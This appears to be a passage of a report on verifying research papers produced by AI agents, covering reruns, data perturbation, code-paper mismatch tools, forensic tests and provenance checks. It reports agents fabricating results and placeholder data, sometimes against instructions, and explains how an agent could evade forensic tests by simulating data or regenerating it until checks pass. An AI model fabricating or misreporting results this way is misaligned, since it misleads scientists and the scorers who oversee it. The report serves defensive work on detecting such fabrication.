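An agent can make up results without running the study and still write a paper that follows its plan in every detail. Someone who reads only the text is unlikely to notice. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having an AI agent write machine-learning papers without doing any experiments and giving them to AI reviewers.

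GPT-5 wrote the papers from short topic prompts and invented the results, tables and figures. It used one of five ways to make a paper more convincing, or all five. Three other models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and a paper counted as accepted if its average score reached a threshold. Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. At the stricter threshold, the AI reviewers accepted roughly 32% of these submissions, about the same share as the conference did. Papers above the looser threshold had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human reviewers.

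| How the agent made the invented paper convincing | Accepted (stricter threshold) | Accepted (looser threshold) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable choice of comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
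| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even at the stricter threshold, the invented papers did about as well as real submissions or better. The reviewers also accepted many papers they had doubts about. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the method.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication helped little. In a test with 50 invented papers and 50 real ones, the most accurate reviewer, o3, flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones, so an invented paper was only 1.8 times as likely to be flagged as a real one. GPT-4.1 flagged none. With the new instructions, the reviewers raised more concerns but also accepted more papers, 44% instead of 28% at the stricter threshold.

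Jiang and colleagues had the reviewers read each paper once, without running code or searching the literature, to resemble ordinary peer review. They tested only three reviewer models, all from early 2025 and one company, and newer models may do better. But the writing agent had no information about the reviewers and no feedback from them. An agent in training gets feedback with every score, so it could learn to write even more convincing papers.

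### How often agents invent results

Jiang and colleagues told their agent to invent results, but agents also do this against instructions. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning research tasks to Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments.

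When the agent fabricated results, its logs often showed that its code had failed first, for example because a software package was missing. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated plausible numbers. It still did this when the instructions told it not to fabricate results.

Human reviewers caught some of the invented results. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. But an AI judge that could inspect the code and execution logs found more cases than the reviewers, who mostly read the papers.

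With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of invented results runs from about 49% to 94%. The figure also describes a single agent with a model from early 2025, so a scorer shouldn't treat it as the current rate. A platform can estimate the rate for its own agents by auditing a random sample of their papers in full. If it audits 50 papers and finds no invented results, the true rate is probably below 6%. It would have to repeat the audit whenever developers update their agents, because a new model may invent results more or less often.

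### A results table to check

The agent in the drink-label study has submitted a script, a data file and a paper with the table below. It recruited 600 shoppers and excluded the 24 who finished in under 60 seconds.

| | Grams on the label | Teaspoons on the label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 290 | 286 | |
| Average sugar in the chosen drink (grams) | 22.4 | 19.4 | −3.0 |
| Standard error | | | 1.5 |
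| p-value | | | 0.046 |

The scorer can check this table in four steps, each harder to pass than the last. The script has to run on a clean machine, produce the reported numbers, calculate them from the data, and use the method the paper describes.

### Running the code on a clean machine

The scorer starts a new virtual machine with only the submitted files and the software versions listed in the package, because the agent's own computer may contain files missing from the submission. It then deletes any saved results, disconnects the machine from the internet so that the script can't download finished results, and runs the whole analysis with one command.

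Many failures at this stage have simple causes, such as a file path that exists only on the author's computer. People deserve a chance to fix such faults, but for agents a platform can instead provide the environment used for the check before they submit, and then require the code to run on the first attempt.

Paying people to reproduce studies is expensive. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about $365 to reproduce one study from ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editors' work at the American Economic Association. Much of this money pays for people to work out how someone else's files fit together. If an agent's package runs with one command, the scorer pays mainly for computing, which costs almost nothing for the label study.

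In machine learning, computing is the main expense of this check, and a full rerun can cost as much as the original experiments. The scorer can instead rerun some of the results, chosen at random after the agent submits the paper. If the agent made up five of its ten results, a random sample of three will include at least one of them 92% of the time. If it made up only one, the chance falls to 30%, so the scorer should always rerun the result behind the main claim.

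### Comparing every number

A script that runs without errors may still print numbers that differ from those in the paper. The scorer should therefore compare every reported number, including those in the text. Brodeur and colleagues describe errors such as a lost minus sign, which turns −0.034 into 0.034. A platform can prevent copying errors by requiring the script to write each result to a file under a name such as "difference_grams" and the paper to take its numbers from that file.

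The comparison needs a tolerance. The label study has no random steps after data collection, so its numbers should match exactly, apart from rounding. The SCORE reproductions of published papers allowed a difference of 15% for most numbers and 0.05 for p-values. Under that rule, the study's result would still count as approximately reproduced if a rerun gave a difference of −2.55 grams and a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant. That leniency made sense when analysts had to guess at missing steps in other people's work, but an agent can submit the exact script that produced its table.

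Some analyses need a wider tolerance because they use random numbers or run on hardware that rounds differently from one run to the next. The agent should state in advance how much each number can vary and why. Otherwise it could attribute any mismatch to random variation.

### Changing the data to see whether the numbers change

An agent could pass both checks with a script that prints the number −3.0 without analysing anything. The scorer could look for such a line in the code, but it is easy to miss in a large package. A simpler test is to change the data and run the script again.

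The scorer can first shuffle the two labels among the shoppers, as in the test for vague plans. The new difference should be around zero, with a standard error of about 1.5 grams. A script that calculates the difference has about a 0.4% chance of printing −3.0 again. If the script prints −3.0 after two separate shuffles, the number is almost certainly stored rather than calculated.

Shuffling alone doesn't catch every stored number, because a script can check whether it has received the original file and output the stored number only if it has. The scorer therefore also changes the data in ways that have a predictable effect on the result. If it adds 10 grams of sugar to every drink in the teaspoon group, the difference should rise from −3.0 to exactly +7.0. If it only changes the order of the rows, the difference should stay at −3.0.

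The table below shows what three scripts would print. In the last column, the true difference in the submitted data is −0.4 grams, and the agent has replaced it with −3.0.

| Change to the data | Script that calculates the difference | Script that always prints a stored number | Script that prints a stored number for the original file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Labels shuffled | +0.8 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
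| 10 grams added in the teaspoon group | +7.0 | −3.0 | +9.6 |
| Rows in a different order | −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.4 |

The same method can test individual steps of the analysis. If the scorer changes one shopper's time from 75 to 45 seconds, that shopper's group should shrink by one, which would confirm that the script applies the 60-second rule. Sometimes such a test reveals a step that the paper doesn't mention. For example, a script might count all fruit juice as sugar-free. If 26 of the 286 shoppers in the teaspoon group chose juice, adding 10 grams to every drink in that group would give +6.1 instead of +7.0, and the scorer would know to look for the cause of the difference.

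These tests take seconds for a small dataset. For a large machine-learning model, the scorer can train it on a small part of the data. If the labels in both the training and the test data are random, the model should do no better than guessing. A careful script may cause a false alarm by refusing to run on a file with unexpected values. The platform should therefore tell agents in advance which kinds of changes their scripts must accept, but not which rows it will change.

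### New seeds

If the analysis uses random numbers, the scorer should also run it with new seeds. The agent in the label study might report a bootstrap confidence interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the 576 shoppers. With 10,000 draws, a new seed should move each end of the interval by only about 0.04 grams. A much larger change would suggest an error or a stored result.

In machine learning, seeds can matter much more. Suppose an agent reports 84.0% accuracy from one training run, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The scorer trains the model five times with new seeds and compares the average with the reported figure. If the agent ran only one seed, its figure will be within about 1.1 points of that average 95% of the time. The best of 20 runs is typically about 0.9 points above the average across seeds, so an agent that tried 20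 seeds and reported the best would still fall within 1.1 points of the scorer's average about two times in three.

Rerunning the code with more seeds barely helps the scorer tell whether the agent picked a lucky one, because the reported figure comes from a single run and could differ from the average by chance. The scorer can avoid this problem by using the average from the new seeds instead of the agent's figure. The agent then gains nothing by looking for a lucky seed, and the scorer doesn't need to prove that it did.

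### Comparing the code with the method in the paper

A script can pass all these tests and still use a different method from the one in the paper. The paper on drink labels describes a simple difference between two averages, but the script might adjust both averages for the shoppers' ages. Without the adjustment, the difference would be −2.6 grams with a p-value of 0.08. The script would still run, regenerate the table and respond correctly to shuffled labels. It would also give +7.0 after the scorer added 10 grams, because the adjustment doesn't affect that change. Someone has to read the code alongside the paper to find the problem.

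AI systems can do some of this reading, but they miss a lot. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 mismatches between papers and their code. People had reported 92 of them on GitHub or in papers that tried to reproduce earlier work, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering research code. In one example, the paper described two values without any limits, but the code restricted both to between 0 and 1. The dataset excludes ordinary bugs and settings that a user can easily change to match the paper.

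Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models the papers and code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real ones. False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked additional mismatches that models had reported in 20 papers, and 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5 were valid.

If 200 of 1,000 papers have a serious mismatch between code and paper, and a tool finds 46.7% of them without false alarms, about 107 of the roughly 907 papers that pass will still have one. The share with a mismatch is 20% among all the papers and 12% among those that pass, so passing the check is only modest evidence that the code and paper agree.

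The models had the most trouble with steps that were in the code but missing from the paper. Examples include the hidden age adjustment and many forms of p-hacking. Most of the leading models also did worst on the newest papers, probably because their training data included some of the older papers and code. An agent's papers are always new, so a tool may find a smaller share of their mismatches than the models found overall.

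In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the detection of mismatches between a paper and its code by searching in both directions. Some AI agents take statements from the paper and look for them in the code, while others take important steps from the code and look for them in the paper. Because a short description can fit several valid programs, the two groups then discuss apparent mismatches. A filter removes trivial details, such as how the program sets up its folders.

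With GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the real mismatches in the same dataset, compared with 58.7% for a single agent doing the whole job, and processed only 7% more text. Across four models, the average gain was largest for steps missing from the paper, at 28.5 percentage points. Without the filter, the share of reported mismatches that counted as valid fell from 94% to 74%.

The improvement looks substantial, but Liu and colleagues tested their own system, and no independent group has confirmed the result. Their model was also newer than Baumgärtner and Gurevych's, and they used a different AI judge to decide which reports matched a known mismatch, so the fair comparison is with 58.7%, not 46.7%. In 20 recent conference papers, the system reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid, but nobody knows how many mismatches both missed.

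If the tool detects 80.4% of faulty papers, their share among the papers that pass would fall from 20% to about 5%. But most of the real mismatches in the dataset were probably accidental. If an agent's reward depends on passing the check, training will favour the kinds of mismatch the tool misses.

A platform can make the search easier by requiring a list of every exclusion, recoded variable and control variable in the analysis. Any such step that is in the code but not on the list then counts as a mismatch, and a reader no longer has to decide whether it was important enough to mention.

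### Letting an AI system redo the analysis

A scorer can have another AI system write new analysis code instead of running the agent's. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tried this with 180 published studies from the SCORE programme. For each study, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and a one-sentence version of the claim, but not the original code. They told the model to calculate its results from the data and not copy them from the paper. It analysed each study five times, starting afresh each time, and each run could cost at most $5.

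For 11 studies, the model never produced a usable effect size. For the other 169, it reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of cases. Its average effect size was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of cases and within 0.20 in 50%, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation). Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, reached the same conclusion as the original slightly more often and came within 0.05 of its effect size in 34% and 31% of cases.

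In the label study, the standard deviation is 18 grams, so a reduction of 3 grams gives a d of 0.17. A result within 0.05 of that d could be a reduction of anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 grams. The looser limit of 0.20 would accept anything from a reduction of 6.6 grams to an increase of 0.6 grams. For small effects like this one, a match within 0.20 is almost no evidence that the original result was right.

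The three-quarters of studies that the model didn't closely match weren't necessarily wrong. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model had to use data from a later replication. Many claims also allow several reasonable analyses. In 82 studies that human analysts had previously reanalysed, the model came within 0.05 of the original effect in 40% of cases, compared with 28% for the human analysts. A platform that deducted points for every miss would penalise many sound papers.

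### Whether the checker is independent

A checker is useful only if it would reach a different verdict when the claim is wrong. Agreement with published papers can't show that it would, because nearly all the published studies reported support for their claims, so a checker that always answered "supported" would have agreed with almost all of them.

Some results from Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model leaned towards the published answer. In the 82 studies with human reanalyses, it reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases, compared with 83% for the human analysts. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original effects but only at 0.11 with the human reanalyses, though with 82 studies the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.3.

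The human analysts were free to choose any analysis they could defend, whereas the model was told to test one specific claim. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that this difference may also have led the model to choose analyses closer to the original. They do not interpret the comparison as showing that either the model or the human analysts were more accurate.

How much of the paper the model received made little difference. It came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24% of studies with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. If it had been copying statistics from the paper, it should have done much worse with only the abstract, which usually doesn't contain them. But in all three conditions, the model had access to the direction of effect that the claim predicted.

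The similar results also show that this kind of check does little to test whether the methods section is correct, since the model does about as well without that section. The scorer still has to compare the paper with the submitted code.

Holtdirk and colleagues looked for other sources of bias. The rate of close matches differed by only 4 percentage points between a prompt that encouraged the model to support the claim and one that encouraged it to be sceptical. They also found no sign that the model had memorised the published effect sizes, although it may have encountered some of the studies in training. Memorisation is less of a concern for new papers by agents, but a checker that has just read a result might accept it too readily.

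A platform can test whether its checker relies on the paper by shuffling the group labels in the data and leaving the paper unchanged. The paper on drink labels would still claim that teaspoons reduce sugar, but the data would no longer contain an effect. At the 5% level, a significant reduction should appear in about 2.5% of shuffled datasets. If the checker supports the claim in 30% of them, it is relying on the paper. The platform can reduce this bias by giving the checker only the data and a neutral question, such as whether the two groups chose drinks with different amounts of sugar.

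Independence also depends on who built the checker. A checker that uses the same model as the original analysis may repeat its mistakes, and even a model from another company may miss some of the same errors.

### Human teams and AI systems

Brodeur and colleagues compared people and AI in a randomised experiment. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article, find errors in its code and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Teams in a third group, the AI-led one, could not read the article, code or data themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT.

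| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% doesn't show what AI systems can do now. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results with only small adjustments, so the failures came from the teams or their tools, not from the articles.

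Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results almost equally often, but the human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors. A checker that is good at getting code to run may not be good at noticing when the code is wrong. A platform should therefore measure the two abilities separately, for example by planting known errors in some packages and counting how many the checker finds.

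### Wrong results that reproduce exactly

The same experiment shows that working code can contain serious errors. Each event included two articles whose code the organisers knew to be faulty, yet all the selected results could be reproduced, because running the same faulty code on the same data gives the same wrong result. The faults included wrongly merged datasets, badly defined variables and samples that didn't match the article.

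The drink-label script could have a similar fault. If some shoppers left without choosing a drink, the survey panel's file might record their sugar as 0 grams. The script would count them as having chosen a sugar-free drink, and if more of them were in the teaspoon group, the labels would appear to work. The script would still pass every test that only shuffles labels or adds a fixed amount of sugar. The scorer could find the error by adding a few invented shoppers who made no choice and checking whether the script leaves them out.

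P-hacked results reproduce as reliably as honest ones, but with working code, the scorer can also run the other reasonable analyses. If only 2 out of 24 are significant, the result depends heavily on the choice of analysis, whether or not the agent chose it because it gave a significant result.

Repeated analyses by an AI system may also help show how much a result depends on such choices. In Holtdirk and colleagues' study, the range of the model's five estimates generally followed a similar pattern to the range among human analysts. A wide range would be a reason to examine the paper more closely, but a narrow one would be weaker evidence because the model may have chosen much the same analysis each time.

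All these tests take the 600 rows as given, even if the agent invented them or kept only the best of twenty studies.

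## Checking where the shared data came from

When a script reproduces every number in a paper, the scorer knows that the numbers follow from the data file, but not where the file came from. In the drink-label study, the agent could skip the survey panel and write a short program that invents 600 shoppers. It would have 24 of them finish in under 60 seconds and, among the rest, give the teaspoon group drinks with 3 grams less sugar on average. The analysis script would still reproduce the results table and respond correctly to any change the scorer made to the data.

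Invention is one of four defects that a shared dataset can have.

| Defect | In the label study | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shares only the final file | 576 rows, with the 60-second rule already applied | The panel's original file and the script that cleans it |
| The agent drops cases before sharing | 582 rows, presented as everyone who took part | The panel's own count of shoppers |
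| The agent invents the data | 600 rows from a random number generator | Evidence from the panel that it interviewed these people |
| Someone changes the files after publication | A new version that no longer matches the one behind the paper | A copy or fingerprint from the day of submission |

Sharing only the final data file is often innocent, but it keeps readers from seeing how the data were cleaned. Results in the *Psychological Science* articles were reproduced far less often from raw data than from final data.

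Deleting a few cases can produce a false result as effectively as inventing all of them. Suppose that in the real data, the teaspoon labels lower sugar by only 1 gram, with a p-value of about 0.5. The agent deletes 18 of the 286 shoppers in the teaspoon group, whose drinks averaged 54 grams of sugar, about as much as a half-litre bottle of cola. The difference grows to 3.2 grams and the p-value falls to 0.03. The groups now have 290 and 268 members, which wouldn't look odd if a coin toss had assigned each shopper.

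Researchers who pool data from medical trials check for missing cases. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* (2026), a combined analysis of fertility trials, describes requesting the record of every randomised participant, including those the original report left out of its analyses. The protocol in *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection*, which concerns treatments for depression, also calls for recalculating the published averages and standard deviations from the shared file. A scorer can do both checks within minutes, but the list of participants has to come from the panel, because an agent that deleted 18 of 600 shoppers can also report that it recruited 582.

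### Invented datasets since 2023

In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare showed that GPT-4, with a tool that let it run Python code, could produce a fake clinical dataset on request. The data wrongly showed that one of two eye operations was better than the other, according to AI Scholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a repost of a *Nature* news report. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu checked the fake data and found inconsistencies, but only after a thorough examination.

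Another reviewer had less trouble. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, lists seven flaws found with a quickly written script. Some patients' names didn't match their sex, some operations took place at weekends, and suspiciously many patients were 17 years old. No values were missing, which is hard to believe in a surgical trial but normal in an online survey that doesn't let people skip questions. The post adds that a fake trial would have no registry entry or backup data to show investigators.

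Two years later, many of these flaws could be avoided. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 forensic tests on them, and 103 (33.9%) detected signs of fabrication. They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had a customised version of the model invent 12 more datasets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%) detected signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each test wrongly flags 5% of genuine datasets, 4.6% is about the rate expected for data from real patients.

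Detectors trained on one model's invented data also don't work well on a newer model's. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for invented results tables in papers about language technology. Their detector compares how surprising a table's numbers and headings are to a language model, and combines this with simpler signs such as repeated values. With about 5% false alarms, it caught 93.3% of the papers invented by GPT-4o but only 21.8% of those from GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training.

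If 200 of 1,000 papers had tables invented by the newer model, the detector would catch about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 43 honest papers. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing papers to examine by hand. They studied tables, and these rates don't apply directly to full datasets, which contain more material to test.

People also struggle to recognise invented laboratory data. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscopy images from AI-generated ones. The scientists were right 40% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

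Small changes to real data may be the hardest to find. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) took an unremarkable nanowire measurement and had ChatGPT add a peak that physicists would associate with Majorana modes, a long-sought phenomenon. The peak changed only a strip several pixels wide, so nearly all of the data was still genuine.

### What forensic tests look for

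The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, their answers add up to a whole number. The average is that total divided by 25, so it has to be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. To test a reported average of 3.47, the scorer takes these steps:

1. Multiply the average by the number of people: 3.47 × 25 = 86.75.
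2. Round to the nearest whole number, which gives 87.
3. Divide by the number of people again: 87/25 = 3.48.
4. Compare the result with the reported average. Since 3.48 is not 3.47, no set of 25 whole-number answers could have produced 3.47.

An average of 3.48 would pass, because a total of 87 divided by 25 people is exactly 3.48. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so an average typed at random has a 75% chance of failing.

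In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) applied the method to 260 psychology articles. Of the 71 that had suitable averages, 36 contained at least one impossible value. They requested the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each. A typing mistake or an unreported missing answer can produce an impossible average, so an error isn't necessarily fraud.

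The test works only on small samples. If N people answer L items, which the researchers average into one score and report to D decimal places, some values are impossible only when

N × L < 10^D

The average of 19.4 grams for the 286 shoppers in the teaspoon group can't fail the test, because it has only one decimal place and the group has more than 10 people. Percentages are easier to test, since 24.6% is 0.246, which has three decimal places. If the paper reported that 24.6% of this group chose a sugar-free drink, the scorer would know something was wrong, because 70 shoppers would be 24.5% and 71 would be 24.8%.

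Other tests need the individual rows. One checks the last digits of precise measurements, which should occur about equally often. Among 600 completion times in whole seconds, about 60 should end in 7, and 95 would be far more than chance would be likely to produce. But people round their own age or weight when they report it, so a file of real data can contain too many zeros and fives.

Random assignment also leaves small differences between groups, and their absence can be suspicious. If shoppers' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average ages of the two groups will differ by less than 0.05 years only about 3% of the time. Five unrelated characteristics would all match that closely in about one in 30 million studies. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes an analysis that applied a method of this type, devised by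 John Carlisle, to 5,087 trials. With a strict threshold, the method flagged about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not retracted.

Invented data may also lack correlations that real data would have. For example, shoppers who say they are trying to eat less sugar should tend to choose less sugary drinks. If a program fills in each column separately, that correlation will be close to zero. Taloni and colleagues found very weak correlations of this sort in their first 12 datasets.

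In physics, invented measurements can instead agree too exactly. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, compared a real experiment on an electrical circuit with data from a script written by a language model. Voltage, current and resistance should obey Ohm's law, but separate measurements of them always disagree slightly. The typical disagreement was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment and 0.00000000000000005 ohms in the invented data, which is a computer's rounding error. The paper draws sweeping conclusions about language models from a single experiment, but a scorer could use the same comparison wherever a law connects several measured quantities.

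### Why an agent can pass these tests

An agent can run the forensic tests before it submits anything. Scrutiny, a package for the free statistics program R, includes GRIM, and the other tests take a few lines of code. Taloni and colleagues used the failures of one batch to improve the next. They did this by hand, but an agent would do it automatically. Frolov and Kravchenko gave ChatGPT recordings of a laboratory amplifier's noise, and it generated new noise with the same spectrum.

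GRIM also can't detect an agent that invents 25 answers and then calculates their average, because an average of 25 whole numbers always passes. The test catches only agents that invent the average directly.

A strict policy on forensic tests could even favour invented data. Suppose a platform uses ten independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 5% of honest datasets. Only about 60% of honest datasets would pass all ten (0.95^10). An agent with a realistic simulation would fail just as often on its first attempt, but it could keep generating new datasets until one passed, which would take fewer than two attempts on average. An honest agent couldn't do this because it has only the data from the 600 shoppers it recruited.

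A scorer should therefore give no points for passing these tests and treat a failure as a reason to check the data's origin. The tests are still worth running because they take almost no effort and agents often fabricate carelessly. Chen and colleagues found agents substituting placeholder data after their code had failed. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the Earth sciences, reports that after failed downloads, agents put random numbers in variables named like climate model output. An automatic check of the code now stops any program that does this, and the agents' tools must report a missing source instead of supplying synthetic data. The check wouldn't stop an agent that saved random numbers to a file and loaded them as real data.

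Better forensic tests may help for a while, but *Scientific slop* (2026) argues that fabrication is likely to outpace them, because plausible data are easy to generate and take a lot of time and effort to verify. This difference in effort is smaller if the scorer can get evidence from whoever collected the data.

### Starting from the raw files

The check on origin that takes the fewest resources is to require the raw files and every script that turns them into the final dataset. In the label study, the scorer would start from the panel's original export, run the cleaning script, and confirm that it produced the 576 rows the agent analysed. An agent already has all these files, so the check mainly needs storage and computing, though the storage can be substantial when an instrument produces terabytes.

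A request for raw data can expose problems before anyone analyses the data. According to *Can I trust this paper?*, the journal editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 manuscripts with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 immediately, and 19 of the other 20 were rejected because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. Human authors may withdraw because they are afraid or have lost their files. An agent has neither reason to withdraw, so it may generate the data the scorer asks for.

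How hard it is to fake data depends on the files. Reeves-McLaren compares two versions of an X-ray measurement. The processed version is a two-column text file, which a language model can help to fake in minutes. The raw file from a large research facility also records the beam energy, detector state, instrument geometry and collection time. These details have to be consistent with one another for a specific instrument on a specific date, and much of the information needed to fake them isn't public. A survey export has far less of this structure, so raw files offer less protection in the label study than in a physics experiment.

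Requiring more data may also make fabrication harder. Frolov and Kravchenko found that ChatGPT could imitate the few datasets in a typical paper but lost track of earlier changes over a long series of measurements. They therefore recommend sharing the thousands of files that a real experiment produces. This is a barrier for now, but they tested a chat application. An agent could stay consistent more easily by writing one program to simulate the whole experiment and keeping the settings in a file. A real dataset with a few altered values would also pass this check, since most of its files would be genuine.

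### Records outside the agent's control

A scorer can learn more by asking the panel. The panel knows how many people it invited, when each one started and finished, and how much it charged. If it sends the platform its own copy of the answers, the scorer can compare that copy with the shared file row by row. Deleted shoppers, altered answers and invented people would appear as differences. A laboratory can likewise send the platform the records that its instruments create automatically.

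Once the platform has an agreement with a panel or laboratory, each comparison takes little effort. Setting up the agreements takes work, though, and small laboratories may not have usable records. A dishonest supplier can confirm false data, so the platform should know who owns the supplier. A panel's records also can't prove that its interviews were with people rather than bots.

If the supplier can't release the data, or might later lose them, it can log fingerprints during collection. These are the same hashes that can prove the date of a plan, written here in the same notation. The supplier links them so that each fingerprint depends on everything before it:

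h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ record 3)

After the 600th shopper, the panel sends h₆₀₀ and the number of records to the platform. If the agent later deletes shopper 212 or changes that person's drink, every fingerprint from h₂₁₂ onwards will change, so the last one won't match the h₆₀₀ the platform received. The platform can also fingerprint the deposited files at submission and repeat the calculation every few months to detect later changes.

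Fingerprints take almost no effort to calculate, but they can reveal only changes made to the data afterward. Frolov and Kravchenko make this point about storing data in a blockchain, since AI could alter each file just after the measurement. The instrument or the panel should therefore calculate the fingerprint before the agent receives the data. If the agent calculates it, the fingerprint can't rule out that the agent invented the data beforehand.

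### Contacting sources and collecting some data again

When a scorer doubts the panel's records, it can ask a random sample of the shoppers whether they took part. If a share f of the rows is invented and n people are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one invention is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A sample of 30 rows has a 96% chance of including at least one invented row if 10% of the rows are invented, but only a 45% chance if 2% are. Some people won't reply, and their silence doesn't prove that they don't exist. If only half reply, the sample shrinks to 15 and the 96% chance falls to 79%.

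The panel has to contact the shoppers itself, because it shouldn't give the platform anyone's name. The shoppers must have agreed beforehand to be contacted. The check requires a small payment per reply and some staff time. Shoppers may remember taking part but not which drink they chose, so this check is better at finding invented people than altered answers. The same approach works for other sources, such as clinics that supplied patients or archives that supplied documents.

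Collecting a small part of the data again tests the values themselves. For the label study, the platform could pay the panel to interview 60 new shoppers, for about 10% of the original recruitment cost. That is too few to test the effect of the labels, because the difference between two groups of 30 would have a standard error of about 4.6 grams, and the scorer could hardly distinguish a reduction of 3 grams from no effect. But the average over all 60 shoppers would have a standard error of 2.3 grams. If the average was 21 grams in the agent's file and 32 among the new shoppers, the difference would need an explanation. An agent that invented its data based on a good earlier survey would still pass.

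The check is much stronger when the original objects still exist. If an agent claims to have measured the hardness of 200 metal samples, a second laboratory can remeasure ten of them and compare the results with the values in the file. A stricter check is to repeat the whole procedure, as the chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses* requires. Reeves-McLaren notes that it is one of the very few journals to require independent replication before publication, and that it rejected 7.5% of submissions from 2010 to 2016 because the results were irreproducible. Repeating a whole procedure takes far more work than measuring ten samples, so a platform might save it for the most important claims.

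### Rerunning computational experiments

In machine learning, an agent's data are often the results of its own runs, so instead of contacting sources, a scorer can rerun a random sample of those runs, as when checking the code. This time the scorer keeps the original settings and seeds and compares the output with the saved files.

A scorer can check a long training run in parts. If the run took 100 GPU-hours and the agent saved the model's state 20 times at equal intervals, the scorer can start from one saved state, train until the next, and compare the result with the state the agent saved. This takes 5 GPU-hours. Retesting the final model takes even less and shows whether it reaches the reported accuracy. However, if the agent altered only one interval and the scorer repeats one at random, the scorer has a 95% chance of missing the change.

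A number from a genuine run can also be attached to the wrong claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers from a benchmark in which nine agents worked on 15 open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report the accuracy from one seed as the result of another.

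Searching the files for each reported number is therefore a poor check. In the same data, it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of those it couldn't certify were traceable too, so a scorer shouldn't deduct points for them. A platform can avoid much of this guessing by requiring the agent to attach a run's identifier to every number, so the scorer can find which run to repeat.

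### Data that nobody outside may see

Some honest research uses data that can't be shared. Suppose an agent uses 5,000 hospital records to study whether a drug shortens patients' stays, and the law forbids the hospital to release them. A score that rewards open data would rank this study below a survey that someone made up, as long as the survey's data can be downloaded.

A trusted third party can do the checking instead. It could be the hospital's research office, a national statistics agency or a data archive, as long as it doesn't benefit from the agent's score.

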